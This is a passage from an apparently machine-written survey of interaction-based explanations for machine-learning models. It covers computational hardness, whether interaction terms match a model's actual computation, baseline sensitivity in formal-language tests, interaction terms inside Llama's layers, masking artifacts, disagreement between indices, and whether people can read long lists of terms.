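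When inputs interact, how much one input can change the prediction depends on which others can also vary. Refaeli and colleagues proved that the problem is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard for some fixed maximum order, which makes it as hard as for unrestricted neural networks. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and here the choice is which inputs to fix and the responses are changes to the rest. Under standard assumptions, even an algorithm with a perfect verifier would have to call it more than a polynomial number of times in the worst case. The theorem doesn't show that the problem is this hard for every model with pairwise terms.

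The paper gives two ways to return to a linear number of rounds of solver calls, although each call can be slow. One is to require a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if each term uses different values for the inputs that vary. The paper's example has three binary inputs with values (1, 0, 1) and two terms that share the second input. When the second input is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so fixing the first and third inputs guarantees a positive score. The stronger guarantee fails because the first term could use 0 while the second uses 1, for a total of −4. Under this guarantee, each term's worst case can be found separately, and an optimisation program can find the smallest set of inputs to fix. But that set may be larger than the original guarantee requires.

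The other way keeps the original question but restricts the overlap between groups. We merge any groups that share an input, and repeat until no two groups overlap. If all the merged groups are small, we can find each one's worst case separately. This guarantee therefore depends on overlap as well as order. Twenty separate groups of five inputs have order 5 and don't need merging. A sequence of 99 pairs, in which each input interacts with the next, has order 2 but merges into one group of 100. A tensor train can easily handle the same sequence, storing its masked scores with vectors of three numbers.

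On each of nine datasets with small merged groups, the method found smaller sets on average than two greedy searches that remove one input at a time. On the HELOC data, its sets contained 21 percent of the inputs and took 710 seconds on average to find, while the greedy searches' sets contained 55 and 62 percent and took about 3,000 seconds. On the California data, which has few inputs, the greedy searches were five times as fast. With the stronger guarantee, the method's average set was the smallest on only four of the nine datasets. In the bicycle models, the method solved every case with pairs and triples but had much more difficulty finishing with groups of four, where merged groups could have up to six inputs.

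## Whether the terms match what the model computes

An explanation with an R² of 1 reproduces all the masked outputs. We can't tell from those outputs whether the model computes them by adding up the same terms, for example whether some part of it detects "not" together with "bad" and adds 6.

### Same scores, different steps

Two simple programs can both score "not bad film":

- An adding program starts at 0 and adds −1 for "not" and −3 for "bad". It then adds 6 if both are present, −1 if "bad" and "film" are present, and 1 if all three words are.
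- A branching program looks for "not". If it finds "not", it returns 2 when "bad" is also present and −1 when it isn't. Otherwise it returns −4 for "bad film", −3 for "bad" alone and 0 for anything else.

Both programs produce all eight scores of the running example. Möbius coefficients, Fourier coefficients and interaction indices depend only on those scores, so the two programs have identical terms. But the branching program never computes a 6, and it ignores "film" whenever "not" is present.

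To tell the programs apart, we have to change a step inside them. If we disable the adding program's step for "bad" with "film", the score of the full phrase rises from 2 to 3. In the branching program, the only step that combines those two words is the one that returns −4, and disabling it leaves the full phrase's score at 2.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built a similar pair from small networks of noisy units. The units feed back into each other in one network and form a one-way chain in the other. After two time steps, both networks give the same output with the same probability for every input, so setting the input and reading the output can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Also recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

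He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far in a six-digit sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find the hidden units that carried this running answer, they replaced the activations of some units with those from another sequence. They looked for the smallest set of units whose replacement made the network continue from the other sequence's answer more than 90 percent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four. The networks give the same answers but perhaps not the same exact probabilities, so they match less closely than the two programs do.

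Looking inside a network may still leave several possible accounts of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a small network that computes the parity of two inputs perfectly. Many parts of the network could each do the whole task alone, and each part had several valid interpretations.

### Recovering the rules of a formal language

It is easier to test whether the terms identify which inputs a model relates to each other. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema tested this on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from copies with a small error. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy on training and test strings, which is strong evidence that they had learned the rules.

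The first of the three languages is the one mentioned earlier, whose first two symbols are always identical. The second consists of strings of up to 20 correctly nested round and square brackets. The third consists of palindromes, in which each symbol in the first half must match one in the second. The rules of each language determine which symbols should interact.

Jumelet and Zuidema compared seven methods:

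- Group ablation measures the change in output when two symbols are removed together.
- Archipelago groups symbols that seem to interact and measures the output when only one group remains.
- The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index average joint effects over many masks.
- The Hessian method uses the network's second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes with another. One variant multiplies them by the input, and another, Integrated Hessians, adds them up along a path from a baseline.

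As before, the score is the average rank of the correct partner, where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0.5. The table shows the LSTM's results on brackets.

| Method | Zero vectors | Other bracket type | Symbols drawn independently | Symbols drawn together | Symbols drawn to fit the kept ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
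| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | | | |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | | | |

The two Hessian methods that need no baseline scored 0.413 and 0.542.

Replacing each removed bracket with the other type works so well because, under the nesting rule, a bracket has a larger joint effect with its partner than with any other bracket. Suppose the output is 1 for a correctly nested string and 0 otherwise. Swapping one bracket of a matching pair breaks the string, but swapping both repairs it, so their joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Swapping two brackets from different pairs leaves the string broken, so their joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Natural text has no equivalent swap, so the results for replacements drawn to fit the kept symbols are more relevant to language models.

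Scores on the other languages depended just as much on the baseline. On palindromes, group ablation and the two Shapley methods scored between 0.45 and 0.47 with zero vectors, but at least 0.999 with baselines sampled from well-formed palindromes. On strings with two identical first symbols, Archipelago scored 1.00 with baselines from corrupted strings and 0.24 with baselines from well-formed ones, while Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 with corrupted strings and 1.00 with well-formed ones.

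With a suitable baseline, interaction scores can recover a rule that a network has learned, but not how the network applies it. A network could match brackets by keeping a list of the open ones or in some other way, and interaction methods would give the same scores if its outputs were the same. Group ablation can even get a perfect score without being a true interaction measure, since it doesn't subtract the separate effects of the two symbols.

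Jumelet and Zuidema then tried four of the methods on RoBERTa, a language model tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Here each word's partner was the word it depends on in the sentence's parse tree. Group ablation with padding tokens scored best, at 0.757. Zero vectors, which had done badly on the formal languages, gave the Shapley interaction index its best result, 0.746. Either the formal-language results don't carry over to larger models, or RoBERTa relies less on these grammatical links than expected. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart, because nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa should have.

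### Interaction terms inside language models

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) looked for interactions in a model's internal activations and then tested whether the model used them. They gave models unfinished texts about dates. In one, a conference lasts from January 13 to March 13, and a second period of the same length starts on May 13, so the correct next word is "July". If A, B and C are the numbers of the three months, the answer is month C + (B − A), counting on from December to January where needed.

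They ran all 1,728 combinations of three months, with ten versions of the surrounding text. At each layer they took the activation vector at the last token and split it by functional ANOVA into a mean, one term for each month, one for each pair and one for all three. Every combination occurs equally often, so the months are independent and Hoeffding's decomposition applies exactly. The averages use only complete prompts.

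The task requires interactions between the months. If we know only A, B − A is equally likely to be any number of months, so information about the difference must be in the pair term for A and B. Likewise, if we know only two of the three months, all twelve answers are equally likely, so information about the answer must be in the three-way term. If the cycle had two months instead of twelve, the task would be three-input parity.

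The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The model ranked the correct month first for 62 percent of prompts and in the top three for 85 percent. The paper plots each interaction term's share of the variance without giving percentages. The share of the A–B term peaked at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the share of the three-way term rose sharply. For one version of the prompt, the interaction vectors at layer 15 had an average length of 3.3 for A and B, 1.7 for C and A, and 1.2 for B and C, taken over pairs of different months.

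Arora and colleagues tested what the terms do by changing the last token's activation at one layer and letting the model continue normally:

- **Removing a term.** Removing the A–B term did the most damage at layers 15 to 17. Removing the three-way term sharply lowered accuracy after layer 17. Removing either of the other pair terms had little effect at any layer.
- **Keeping only the mean and one term.** The A–B term was enough to preserve accuracy until about layer 17. From then on, the three-way term was enough, and accuracy even rose above that of the unmodified model.
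- **Changing a term's content.** Replacing the average A–B vector for a difference of two months with the one for six months should change "July" to "November". Such shifts moved the model's preference towards the new answer, mainly at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 on, the same method worked with vectors for the answer itself.

Removing the A–B term at layer 15 stopped the three-way term from rising at layer 18, so the later term depends on the earlier one. An A–B term from prompts about hours could also replace the one from prompts about months and restore the lost accuracy.

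The same sequence appeared in seven Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and in tasks with weekdays and musical notes. In the Gemma models, the change from the pair term to the three-way term was spread over more layers.

These results describe the model's computation much more closely than masked scores can. They also show why an exact decomposition isn't sufficient. The terms for B with C and for C with A were clearly organised by the difference between their two months, but the model hardly used them. Similar structure appeared in a control where the prompt merely listed three months and asked for the second one, while the three-way term stayed near zero.

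Removing a vector from an activation could itself cause damage, as masking a word can. The A–B vectors were also longer than the other pairs' vectors, which might explain part of the difference in damage. But damage alone wouldn't move the answer by a chosen number of months, or make the model more accurate when only the three-way term remained. The evidence that the model uses these two terms is therefore strong, although it doesn't show how individual neurons compute them.

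The method suits tasks with few variables. A prompt with five months would require 248,832 combinations, and one with ten would require about 62 billion. Arora and colleagues also chose a task with a definite arithmetic answer, so they knew what structure to look for. There is no such formula for a film review, and their results don't validate a review's Möbius terms.

### Terms that describe damage

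Masked text is unlike training text, so an interaction may describe how the model reacts to masking. Suppose a model adds up its word scores but subtracts 1 if any word is masked. Subtracting the all-masked output from every score cancels this penalty for masked texts, but leaves the full text's score 1 higher than the sum of its word scores. The Möbius formula assigns this extra 1 to a single interaction among all the words. The +1 for all three words in "not bad film" could come from such a penalty, and the masked scores would not reveal it.

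Experiments provide evidence of this problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how masking can make a model misclassify inputs that still contain the relevant features, and proposes correcting the resulting shift in predictions. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) found that replacement words can interact with the remaining words in BERT and RoBERTa and shift the output in one direction. Reweighting to reduce this effect made the explanations more faithful. Both papers deal with scores for single inputs, but the clearest evidence for interaction scores is the bracket experiment, where changing only the replacement raised the Shapley interaction index from near chance to a perfect score.

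One reply is that the model does produce these outputs, so the terms correctly describe how it responds to masking. That is enough to predict what happens when someone deletes words. To learn how the model processes intact text, we need replacements that keep the text natural, or complete prompts like those about months. We found no experiments that measured how much of a language model's interaction terms comes from damaged text.

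### When indices disagree

Indices can rank the same pairs differently even when the masked scores are correct. Suppose a model adds 1 when inputs a and b are both present, and 2.4 when c, d and e are all present. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair in the triple a third of the triple's effect, so the pair c, d gets 0.8 and ranks below the pair a, b, which gets 1. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give each pair in the triple half of the effect, so c, d gets 1.2 and ranks above a, b.

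The sign of an interaction can also depend on the index used. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) discusses functions whose output is 1 when at least a certain number of inputs are present. With ten inputs and a threshold of five, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, the Banzhaf index gives −0.055 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.022. The joint effect of two inputs is positive when exactly three others are present and negative when exactly four are, and the indices weight these cases differently.

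The inventors of the indices don't agree on which weighting is best. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index can give effects "seemingly incorrect signs", while Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor favours the highest order too strongly. We can defend having several indices by arguing that each answers a different question about the same scores, but then we have to state which question a given explanation answers.

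The choice of index may matter less than the choice of baseline. In Jumelet and Zuidema's experiments, the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor never differed by more than 0.13 with the same baseline, while changing the baseline moved the same index by as much as 0.53. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) also found that two established methods were similarly accurate at recovering interacting pairs from artificial functions with known interactions. The n-Shapley values scored 0.94 to 0.95, and TreeSHAP-IQ, designed for decision trees, scored 0.91.

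These tests measure whether an index finds the right pairs, but two indices can both find them and still rank the remaining pairs differently. A search found no studies that compared the complete rankings of several indices on the same texts.

### Faithful explanations that people can't read

A list of 200 terms may predict masked outputs well and still be of little use to a reader. Reading it takes less than four minutes at one second per term, but using it is harder. If the terms are all pairs and involve 50 words, each word appears in eight terms on average, so a reader would have to find and add up about 16 numbers to predict the effect of removing two words.

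The few tests with people suggest that even small interactions are hard to understand. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for ordinary users, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features. In *FINCH* (2025), people with a lot of machine learning experience tried a tool for displaying higher-order interactions. All of them struggled with the display of interaction effects, though three eventually felt they understood it. Neither result concerns text, and both depend partly on how the tools drew the interactions.

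*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) tested explanations of BERT and BART models that classify whether one text supports or contradicts another. A second network, used in place of readers, learned to predict each model's answers with the help of the explanations. Interactions between phrases helped it most in 9 of 12 comparisons and raised its F1 score by up to 7.9 points. Interactions between single tokens had more evenly spread scores, which makes it harder to pick out the important ones.

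The phrase explanations were not the most complete. Sun and colleagues removed an equal number of tokens chosen by each type of explanation, and in 7 of 12 cases, removing those chosen by single-token scores changed the prediction most often. They cite earlier work in which networks of this kind gave results that correlated with human studies. However, a network trained on thousands of explanations can learn to use patterns that a person would miss, and it can easily add up 16 numbers.

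Some explanations are useful without anyone reading every term. Software can use the full list to choose which words to remove, as in the ProxySPEX tests, or show only the terms that involve a word someone asks about. People can also use trees of phrases, as in the earlier test with two image classifiers. But a search found no experiments in which people used a long list of interaction terms to predict or correct a language model's behaviour. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) offers a possible design. Its six experiments, with 100 people in each, varied features such as the length of an explanation and how often it repeated a variable. A similar experiment could give people the 10, 50 or 200 largest terms for the same text and ask them to predict the model's answer after the wording changes.
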